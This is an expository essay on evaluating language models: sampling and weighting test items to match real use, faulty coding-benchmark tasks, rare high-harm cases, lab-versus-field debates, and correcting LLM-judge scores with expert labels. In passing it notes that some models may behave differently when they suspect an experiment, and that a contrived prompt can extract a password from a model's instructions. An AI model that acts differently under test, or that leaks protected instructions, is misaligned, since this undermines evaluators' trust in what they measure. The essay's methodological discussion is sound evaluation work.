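These successes all concern what models can do. Scores for different abilities tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that they partly reflect a shared general ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on 19 subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64, although some pairs had correlations as low as 0.11. An artificial test can therefore predict a realistic task fairly well just because both depend on general ability. Bias and manipulation depend more on what a model tends to do, which doesn't reliably increase or decrease with ability. In the persuasion study, scores on most tests of honest argument tracked general ability, but scores on two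 of the three reliable tests of manipulation did not.

Artificial tests of a tendency can still predict behaviour in other tasks. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a psychological test in which people pair words with social groups. The models' word associations correlated with discriminatory decisions, even in models that looked unbiased on existing benchmarks. But the decisions also came from prompts written for the study, so the correlation is between two artificial tasks.

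Even for abilities, a high correlation may not help someone who is choosing between similar models. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability, which varies between models with variance A, and something specific to the test, with variance S. The correlation between two such tests is:

A / (A + S)

If A is 9 and S is 1, as might happen in a set that includes both small and large models, the correlation is 0.9. If a company compares only the best models, A might fall to 1, and the correlation between the same two tests would be 0.5. The company should therefore check how well the short test ranks models about as capable as those on its shortlist.

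## How should test items be chosen to represent real use?

Even a test made entirely of realistic tasks can mislead if it contains them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a company's staff mostly use a model to summarise email threads, but most items in the company's test are translation tasks. The average score will mainly reflect how well the model translates.

Unrepresentative test items misled some early researchers of web search. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues explain in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (2026) that several teams at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, tried using the hyperlinks between web pages and concluded that links did not help and probably made the results worse. Links are in fact extremely useful in web search. The teams may have measured their systems correctly, but TREC's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent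 how people used the web. For example, someone who types an airline's name usually wants its home page, and the many links pointing there help a search engine find it. If a test instead asks for any page about air travel, a search engine gets little extra credit for finding that home page.

### Populations, frames and samples

The target population is the set of situations that evaluators want to draw conclusions about, such as all the requests a company's staff will send to the model next year. Nobody has a list of next year's requests, so the evaluators need a sampling frame, which is a source they can draw items from, such as last quarter's log. The log might leave out requests that staff send from their own phones and include test messages from the IT department. Drawing more items from the log would not fix either problem.

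Convenience sampling means taking whatever data is easiest to get. *ShareChat* (2025) describes how researchers gathered two collections of about a million conversations each. For WildChat, they gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to share the logs. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, they recorded conversations on a single website that offered 25 models. People who accept such offers may differ from people who pay for a subscription or use a chatbot under their employer's contract.

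In targeted sampling, evaluators look for a kind of user or request that easily available sources lack. For example, the French government runs a site where people put questions to language models and say which of two answers they prefer. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the conversations and votes, which the government publishes as open data. Evaluators can therefore test models on prompts that people wrote in French, instead of translating English ones. The data don't show what share of all chatbot use is in French.

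Random sampling gives every item in the sampling frame a known chance of selection. Few of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used it, even in part, but usage studies often do. For a 2025 study, OpenAI drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, all the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. The study is good evidence about that group, but not necessarily about businesses or people who don't log in.

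The makeup of a random sample also depends on the unit that researchers draw. If one person sends 91 questions about coding and nine others each send one about cooking, 91% of the messages concern coding but only 10% of the users asked about it. Thomas and colleagues report that the results of live experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, differed by 20% depending on whether researchers aggregated them by interaction, by session or by person.

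Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws from each one separately. The company might take 300 summaries, 300 draft letters and 300 translations from its log. This guarantees enough items of every type. But the sample no longer has the same mix as real use, so the evaluators have to weight each type by its share of real use when they calculate the score.

### Weighting the score

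To restore it, they multiply the accuracy in each stratum by that stratum's share of real use, and add up the results:

weighted score = sum of (usage share × accuracy)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Type of request | Share of use | Test items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.5 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Draft letters | 0.3 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Translations | 0.2 | 800 | 0.90 |

The model gets 850 of the 1,000 items right, so its raw score is 0.85. Its weighted score is much lower:

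0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.71

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80. Its raw score is 0.79, so it appears six points worse than the first model, but its weighted score is 0.77, which makes it six points better for this company.

The weighted score is less precise, though. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluators drew new items in the same way. For the raw score it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. For the weighted score the formula is:

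standard error = √(sum of share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

With the numbers from the table, this gives:

√(0.25 × 0.21 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.24 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.09 / 800) = 0.027

The standard error has risen to about 2.7 points because summaries make up half of real use and the test has only 100 of them. A simple random sample of about 276 requests would have been as precise as these 1,000 items. If the evaluators had used 500 summaries, 300 letters and 200 translations, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. The raw score's smaller error is no reason to prefer it, because the raw score estimates performance on the test's mix of tasks rather than the mix in real use.

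This formula treats the usage shares as exact, which they rarely are. If summaries really make up 0.4 of use and translations 0.3, the weighted score becomes 0.73. Weighting can't make up for requests that the test leaves out. If the three types cover only 90% of what staff ask for, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.74. The 100 summaries also have to resemble the ones that staff need. If they all come from one unusually tidy department, the evaluators will give half the weight to a misleading figure.

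### Usage studies as a source of weights

A company can take usage shares from its own log, but evaluators of a general-purpose chatbot usually have to rely on what its maker publishes. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026. It sorts them by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, asking for something to be done, or expressing a feeling or view. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

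In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs in its chat app and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Evaluators can use such figures to weight test items, but the weights depend on which strata they choose. Managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for many other kinds of work, so a test meant to represent their use should include those tasks too.

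Three companies published studies in autumn 2026 of how scientists use their models, and tests based on the findings would differ. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of those in Claude's chat app and Cowork and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

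Scientists may use the three products differently. But the studies also differ in whom they include, how they define tasks and whether they count sessions or messages, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast is real. An evaluator comparing models as research assistants could calculate their scores with the weights from each study. If the same model scores highest every time, the choice of weights doesn't matter much.

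Outsiders also have few ways to check the companies' figures. Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, examined 111 documents from major AI developers. The documents described potential uses more often than actual ones, rarely reported where or when people used the systems, and often gave too little detail about methods. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, describes one response, the AI Observatory, whose researchers pooled 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had agreed to share. These conversations provide an independent comparison, but they date from 2023 to 2025, and people who agree to share theirs may not be typical.

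### Why real conversations are hard to use

A usage study can show that 11% of conversations produce guidance, but it doesn't provide conversations to use as test items. Companies mostly keep these private, for good reason. Logs that people have made public can still contain private details, a problem that Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) examine in *Chatbot Confessions*. Deleting the details protects the user but can ruin the item. For example, a question about whether two medicines are safe together makes no sense without their names.

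Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A benchmark built from WildChat could likewise mislead evaluators who use it to judge a model for office work.

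Public logs also contain much that evaluators have to remove. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) started from 317 conversations that a marketing-data company selected for their relevance to business research. The conversations included promotional writing and fictional scenarios as well as requests from people who wanted to buy something. Some records ended before the assistant finished its answer.

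A practical solution is to weight test items using a usage study, and to get the items from people who consent to share theirs or from people in the use case who write new ones. The weights then come from a large sample, and the evaluators can read every item they use.

### Missing users and changing use

Logs overrepresent whoever adopts a product first. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about 80% of early ChatGPT users had typically masculine names. By early 2026, users with typically feminine names made up over half, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Names are a rough guide to gender, but a test set built from the earliest conversations would clearly reflect a different group from today's users. Logs also leave out people who tried a chatbot and gave up, such as the Indian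 health workers who preferred to ask their colleagues.

User requests also change over time. Gizmodo reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. If a model answered 60% of work requests and 90% of other requests correctly, its weighted score would be 0.76 with the 2024 share and 0.82 with the 2025 share, even though the model hadn't changed. Evaluators should therefore keep the weights fixed to track a model's progress, and update them to measure how well it serves its current users.

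Some changes in use follow the calendar. Anthropic's June report found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. For its previous report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week in February, which would have missed most of this surge. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

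### Requests that people don't make yet

People tend to bring a model the tasks they expect it to do well. In Anthropic's study of scientists, tasks that Anthropic rated in the top fifth for AI capability made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of researchers' working time, EconoTimes reports. In Claude Code, their share was about four times as large. New abilities also create new requests. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages about multimedia rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

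Test items from logs therefore favour what current models can already do. They are suitable for testing how well a new model would handle today's requests, but are a poor guide to whether it could do work that people have so far kept for themselves. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the activity most important to research results, yet it appeared in only 4.2% of sessions in the chat app and Cowork.

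Models may be used little for a task for reasons other than poor performance. Scientists may enjoy having ideas themselves, and some ideas probably come up in sessions that Anthropic classified as something else. Gathering data took an estimated 28.6% of researchers' time but made up only 11.5% of the sessions Anthropic classified, partly because it often involves physical work. To find tasks that people need but don't yet request, evaluators have to look beyond usage logs, for example by interviewing people or using records of their work.

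### When real items are broken

Work records show what people had to do, whether or not a model could have helped. Software projects keep unusually complete records, and several coding benchmarks take their items from these. Maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench Verified showed that a change can pass such a benchmark's tests and still be unfit to merge. The items can also be faulty.

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to offer longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. A program extracted its tasks from the history of real projects. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In 2026 OpenAI audited these tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

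An automatic filter first analyzed each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

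OpenAI describes four main faults. The examples here are invented, and concern a request for a function that lists overdue invoices.

- Overly strict tests demand a detail that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a particular name for an internal variable, and so reject correct solutions.
- Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess, such as leaving out invoices that a customer has disputed.
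- Low-coverage tests check too little, so a function that ignores last year's invoices could pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour, for example by asking for the oldest invoice first when the tests expect the newest.

Three of these faults make good solutions fail, while low-coverage tests let bad ones pass. The top score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had low-coverage tests. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution. Evaluators therefore can't correct the score by adding 30 points for the broken tasks.

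The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either figure, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If 5% of those were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 37%. The filter may be especially likely to miss low-coverage tests, since a model that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review. If engineers had checked a random sample of the unflagged tasks, they could have estimated how many broken ones the filter missed.

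OpenAI has retracted its earlier recommendation that other developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. It attributes the faults to how the tasks originated. Programmers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, often over a long exchange, and they write the tests to check one particular change. The issues and tests may no longer match once a benchmark separates them from that exchange. For example, the model has to guess whether to include disputed invoices because it can't ask, as a real programmer could have.

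OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Such tasks can be complete and fair, but their authors decide what to include, so someone still has to check that the tasks resemble ordinary work. Evaluators who take tasks from work records can also make a test less representative by discarding the broken ones. If tasks that involved long discussions break most often, the remaining test will contain too many simple requests. Repairing a broken task, or replacing it with a working one of the same kind, keeps the mix closer to real use.

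### Rare cases with serious consequences

A sample that matches real use contains few rare cases. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that in OpenAI's 2025 study, 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflections. Most of these were presumably ordinary requests for advice. If one in twenty of them came from someone in serious distress, a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations would include about one from such a person.

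That is far too few to measure how often a model fails on them. When a model makes no mistakes on n items, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. After 20 flawless answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. It takes 600 flawless answers to bring the limit down to 0.5%.

Whether to collect those 600 items depends on how much harm a failure does. The expected harm from one type of request is:

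expected harm = share of use × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose everyday writing makes up 30% of use, fails 10% of the time and does one unit of harm per failure. Conversations with people in crisis make up 0.1% of use and fail 5% of the time, but each failure does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.03 for writing and 0.05 for crises, although crises are 300 times rarer. To estimate the total as precisely as possible from a fixed number of items, evaluators should choose the number from each stratum in proportion to:

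share of use × harm per failure × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

This comes to 0.09 for writing and about 0.22 for crises, so the test should contain about 2.4 times as many crisis conversations as writing tasks. If a failed crisis conversation is only 100 times as bad as a failed letter, the ratio falls to about a quarter. No usage study can determine how much worse a failed crisis conversation is, so evaluators should report the accuracy for crises separately and let readers judge how much weight to give it.

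Separate reporting is also necessary because the extra crisis items would distort a raw average, just as the 800 translations did. If the evaluators instead weight the items by their share of use, a model that failed every crisis conversation would lose at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer who cares about these cases needs a separate minimum score for them.

Oversampling unusual or difficult items is much less useful when mistakes are minor and easy to undo. A company choosing between two models for routine email summaries would learn more from common threads than from unusual ones. Items chosen for their difficulty are also a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use, as OpenAI found when it tried to forecast misbehaviour from prompts that had caused problems before.

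Rare cases are also hard to find. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides topics that involve too few users or conversations, so its published categories may omit the cases that evaluators want. Even someone with full access would need a classifier to search the log. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of crisis conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If crises make up 0.1% of the log, only about 8% of the flagged conversations will involve a real crisis, and people will have to check every flagged conversation.

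The classifier will also tend to miss people who only hint at their distress, and a chatbot may well miss the same hints. Evaluators could ask counsellors or crisis-line staff to write items based on how such people talk. These items would be less authentic than logged conversations, but they could include the hints the classifier misses.

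## When is a less realistic test the better choice?

Evaluators who write their own test items can control how the items differ. Suppose a company suspects that its model misses requests in long email threads. In real mail, long threads also tend to involve more people, older messages and more attachments, and any of these could explain a low score. In invented threads, evaluators can place the same request among 5, 50 or 200 messages and keep everything else the same. They can also rerun the test on next month's model in a few minutes, without reading anyone's mail.

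Artificial tests also avoid inconveniencing or endangering the people a realistic test would involve. For example, researchers should not let an untried model talk to suicidal users to find out how it responds to them. Liao and Xiao include inconvenience and ethical concerns among the burdens of evaluation, along with researchers' time and money.

### Precision, realism and generality

Mutlu's course slides *Methodological Choices* reproduce a page from 1995 in which the psychologist Joseph McGrath describes three conflicting research aims: measuring behaviour precisely, observing it in a realistic situation, and drawing conclusions that hold for many people. A laboratory experiment gains precision, but it intrudes on the situation and narrows the range of people the findings apply to. A field study keeps the situation natural but loses both precision and range. A survey can cover a whole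 population, but researchers ask about behaviour out of context and control very little. McGrath concludes that no study can maximise all three aims and that every method has its own flaws.

Liao and Xiao are less strict, saying that realism can conflict with the other two aims but doesn't always. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for example, combined real patients with random assignment, though its result was imprecise and came from a single health-care provider. McGrath's trade-off is perhaps most useful as a warning about budgets, since money spent on realism can't be spent on more items, more models or more kinds of user.

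### What an artificial result can prove

In a 1983 article, *In defense of external invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics of artificial experiments often misunderstand what the experiments are for. Many are meant to test a theory's predictions about what will happen in the laboratory, not to predict what happens outside it.

Mook's example was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, in which Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. One theory held that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve their hunger, so the monkeys should have become attached to whichever figure fed them. Instead, they preferred the cloth one. Wild monkeys never face this choice, but the result still showed that the theory's prediction was wrong.

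Mook also argued that an artificial experiment can show what is possible, even if it rarely happens. This makes artificial tests useful for checking safety claims about language models. If a developer says that a model will never reveal a password stored in its instructions, a single contrived prompt that extracts the password refutes the claim. Estimating how often users will extract passwords still requires realistic data.

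Finally, Mook thought that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a conclusion. If a model can't find the only deadline in a short, tidy thread, it will probably struggle with a messy thread. This inference is weaker for models than it looks, since a model may fail an artificial test only because the format is odd. Success on the tidy thread is also weak evidence that the model can handle a messy one.

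These arguments don't apply to every benchmark. Mook's defence covers tests of a theory or of what a model can do. But a company that picks a model from a leaderboard is using the scores to predict how well the models will do its own work, so the scores have to predict performance on that work.

### The dispute over everyday memory

In 1978, Neisser complained that memory experiments lacked ecological validity. Banaji and Crowder (1989) published a fierce reply, *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, which imagines an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members study rising dough in bakeries because they consider test tubes unnatural. Banaji and Crowder suggest that such a movement would have paralysed chemistry, and they saw no reason to treat memory differently.

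Banaji and Crowder distinguish how lifelike a method is from how widely its results hold. Everyone agrees that a lifelike method with general results is best and that an artificial method whose results hold nowhere else is worst. The dispute is over which advantage to choose when researchers can have only one, and Banaji and Crowder chose general results.

They gave examples of lifelike studies that taught researchers little. In one, a psychologist recorded events on a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia, such as how many postcards his wife sent. About three months later, she estimated the frequency of 27 kinds of event more accurately than people who hadn't been on the tour. In another, a researcher studied how stereotypes about drivers affect memories of real traffic accidents. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable, and the accidents might have changed the stereotypes, which the researcher measured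 afterward.

In one contrived experiment, people remembered fewer words from a list if the words took longer to say. Other researchers noticed that the Welsh names for digits take longer to say than the English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower than English ones on the digit-memory part of an IQ test, but not on other parts. Field studies confirmed this. An artificial experiment had therefore exposed a fault in a test that people used to judge children.

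Banaji and Crowder also argue that the more complicated a behaviour is, the more control is needed to study it, because a natural setting has too many possible causes to separate. Their argument is strong in the case of the email company, which can't learn from real mail alone whether its model has trouble with length, age or attachments.

In one reply, *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner object to the comparison with chemistry because living beings adapt to their surroundings and also choose and change them. Unlike yeast, people and some language models sometimes behave differently because they suspect an experiment, which limits how far the chemistry analogy can support artificial tests of either. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner also accuse Banaji and Crowder of confusing the scientific method with the laboratory. They argue that the core of the method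 is trying to disprove ideas, which researchers can do anywhere.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis think that Banaji and Crowder attacked a position nobody held by the end of the 1980s. Neisser wrote in 1976 that studying ordinary cognition "would not mean an end to laboratory experiments". Banaji and Crowder also chose their examples selectively, and two weak field studies can't discredit a whole approach. Banaji and Crowder's Welsh digits example even supports a compromise, because researchers had to test the laboratory finding in the field to learn how widely it applied.

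Most memory researchers came to see the two approaches as complementary. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) point out that what researchers study, how they study it and where are logically separate choices, so they can study an everyday kind of memory in a laboratory experiment.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe earlier experiments that show why this matters. Studies in natural settings had often found that people remember better when they recall something freely than when they choose from a set of options. Laboratory studies usually found the reverse. The two groups of researchers had measured different things as well as working in different settings, so the setting was not necessarily responsible. Suppose a witness saw 20 details of a robbery. Asked to describe it freely, she mentions eight, all correct. Made to choose an answer about every detail, she gets 14 right. Her free recall is better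 if we measure the share of her answers that are correct, but worse if we count the correct details.

| | Share of all 20 details she got right | Share of her answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 40% | 100% |
| Forced choice | 70% | 70% |

Laboratory memory researchers had typically measured how much of the original material people remembered, while researchers in natural settings had measured how much of what people reported was correct. Koriat and Goldsmith reproduced the pattern attributed to natural settings in a laboratory by changing the measure and letting people decide what to report. An evaluator whose field study contradicts a benchmark should check whether both used the same metric before blaming the setting.

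Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. But researchers may be more likely to test an effect in the field if they already expect it to hold there, so agreement could be lower for laboratory research in general.

Researchers can also keep using artificial methods out of habit. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Eggs, Butter, Milk*, the retired memory researcher Douglas Hintzman complains that most experiments still give people lists of words to remember. Word lists are convenient and produce numbers, and multiple-choice benchmarks appeal for the same reasons.

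### Should evaluation measure general abilities instead?

Some people would defend less realistic tests by comparing them to aptitude tests. Employers and universities use tests of reasoning or vocabulary that look nothing like a job or a degree. Perhaps evaluators should likewise measure a model's reasoning and let each company work out what the results mean for its own use.

Liao and Xiao reply that aptitude tests earned trust because researchers checked how well they predicted people's later success in life and work, not because they were said to measure intelligence. Critics still say these tests miss the abilities of people who have followed less usual paths. Liao and Xiao call it problematic, even irresponsible, for the field to organise evaluation around abstract capabilities without considering how models affect the people who use them.

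The first part of this reply is convincing, but it still allows an artificial test once someone has shown that the test predicts success. The earlier comparisons of benchmarks suggest that tests of ability are more likely to meet this standard than tests of bias.

Validation is also harder for models than for people. A university can follow thousands of students for years and apply what it learns to the next intake, who will be much like the last. An evaluator may have only a dozen comparable models, and newer models may have replaced them by the time there is data on how they perform in use. Models can also have seen the test questions in training, which would raise their scores without improving their other abilities. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a benchmark on this year's models even if it predicted success for last year's.

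Liao and Xiao's charge of irresponsibility seems too broad, though. Nobody can run a field study of a use that doesn't exist yet, and researchers who want to know whether a model could soon do a new kind of work have to start by testing its abilities. The charge is fair against a company that releases a product based on a reasoning score.

### A biased score or a noisy one?

Evaluators with a limited budget often have to choose between a large automatic test and a small expert one. The automatic test may have a bias, meaning that it would give the wrong answer on average however many items it contained. The expert test may be right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample. A common way to combine the two kinds of error is:

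typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose an LLM judge scores 2,000 summaries and its pass rate is 0.10 too high. With a pass rate near 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 2,000), or 0.011, so the typical error is:

√(0.10² + 0.011²) = 0.10

If experts judge 100 summaries without bias, their typical error is √(0.25 / 100), or 0.05, which is half the LLM judge's. More items would barely reduce the LLM judge's error, because nearly all of it is bias. About 25 expert judgements would be as accurate as the LLM judge's 2,000.

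The automatic score would be the better choice if its bias were below about 0.049. But evaluators can't estimate the bias from the automatic scores alone. They need some expert judgements, which they can then also use to correct the score.

### Correcting an automatic score with a few expert judgements

The evaluators run the LLM judge on 2,000 summaries. They then take a separate random set of 100 from the same source and have both the judge and the experts score them, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The corrected score is:

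automatic mean on the 2,000 − average of (automatic − expert) on the 100

Suppose the LLM judge passes 80% of the 2,000 summaries. On the set of 100, it passes 12 summaries that the experts fail and fails 2 that the experts pass. The judge's score minus the experts' score is 1 for 12 summaries, −1 for 2 and 0 for the other 86, which averages 0.10. The corrected score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

To find its standard error, the evaluators need the variance of the differences. This is the average squared difference minus the square of the average difference:

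0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13

Because the two sets are separate, their sampling variances add up:

standard error = √(0.13 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) = 0.037

The experts' verdicts alone would have a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The correction reduces it to 3.7 points, the same reduction that about 52 more expert verdicts would give.

A worse judge takes this advantage away. Suppose it still passes 80% of the 2,000, but wrongly passes 28 of the 100 summaries and wrongly fails 3. The average difference is now 0.25, so the corrected score is 0.55. The variance of the differences is 0.31 − 0.25², or about 0.25, and the standard error is 5.1 points. Expert ratings alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points. The corrected score is still right on average, but the 2,000 automatic scores don't make it more precise.

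*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general method, which produces valid confidence intervals from a small set of human labels and a large set of machine predictions, even if the predictions are poor. A later refinement multiplies the automatic scores by a weight, so that a poor judge counts for less. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.7 and lowers the standard error to 3.5 points. In the second, the best weight is about 0.5 and lowers the standard error to 4.6 points, so even the worse judge helps a little. Evaluators have to estimate the weight from the data, which makes the gain slightly less certain.

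The correction has limits that don't appear in the formulas. If the experts judge only short summaries because these take less time, they will measure the judge's bias only on short summaries. The bias may also differ between models, so evaluators need new expert judgements for each model they test. The method brings the score into line with the experts' verdicts on these particular items, so it can't correct for unrealistic items, or for experts who disagree with each other or don't share the users' needs.

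### Matching the method to the decision

Early in development, a team mainly needs to discard bad versions and find obvious faults, which Liao and Xiao accept as a reason to use methods that need fewer resources. If a team has 40 versions of a summariser and an expert takes ten minutes per summary, judging 100 summaries from each version would take 667 hours. Using an automatic score to pick three versions for the experts reduces this to 50 hours. However, the score might be biased against the best version and lead the team to discard it. Having the experts also check a few summaries from low-scoring versions reduces this risk and takes little extra time.

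When a company compares two models, any bias that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose one model is five points better and both pass rates are near 0.5. If an LLM judge scores 2,000 items per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the test will probably detect the difference. With 100 expert judgements per model, the standard error is about 7.1 points, and the experts could easily rate the worse model higher. The less realistic test is better here, provided its bias is equal for both models. If the LLM judge adds ten points to one model's score and four to the other's, perhaps because it gives higher scores to the first one's style, the six-point error is larger than the true difference.

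A hundred expert judgements per model can reveal a large difference in bias, but they are too few to show which of two models this close is better. With the error rates from the first example, the difference between two corrected scores would have a standard error of about 5.3 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 560 expert judgements per model. A company might sensibly decide that a five-point lead isn't worth the expense and choose the cheaper model.

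Even a shared bias matters for a release decision. Suppose the company has decided that at least 65% of summaries must be usable. The corrected score of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.77, so it doesn't establish that the summaries meet that threshold. If the estimate stayed at 0.70, about 240 expert judgements would raise the lower limit to 0.65. Without the automatic scores, the company would need about 340.

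Liao and Xiao accept cheap evaluation for an initial academic paper on a new algorithm, but say an organisation would be irresponsible to rely on it alone when releasing a system widely. The organisation needs more evaluation when mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo. A medical chatbot needs a trial with patients or other intended users before general release. A company testing a tool that summarises internal email could give it to one department for a month, link each summary to the original thread, and count how often people open the threads.
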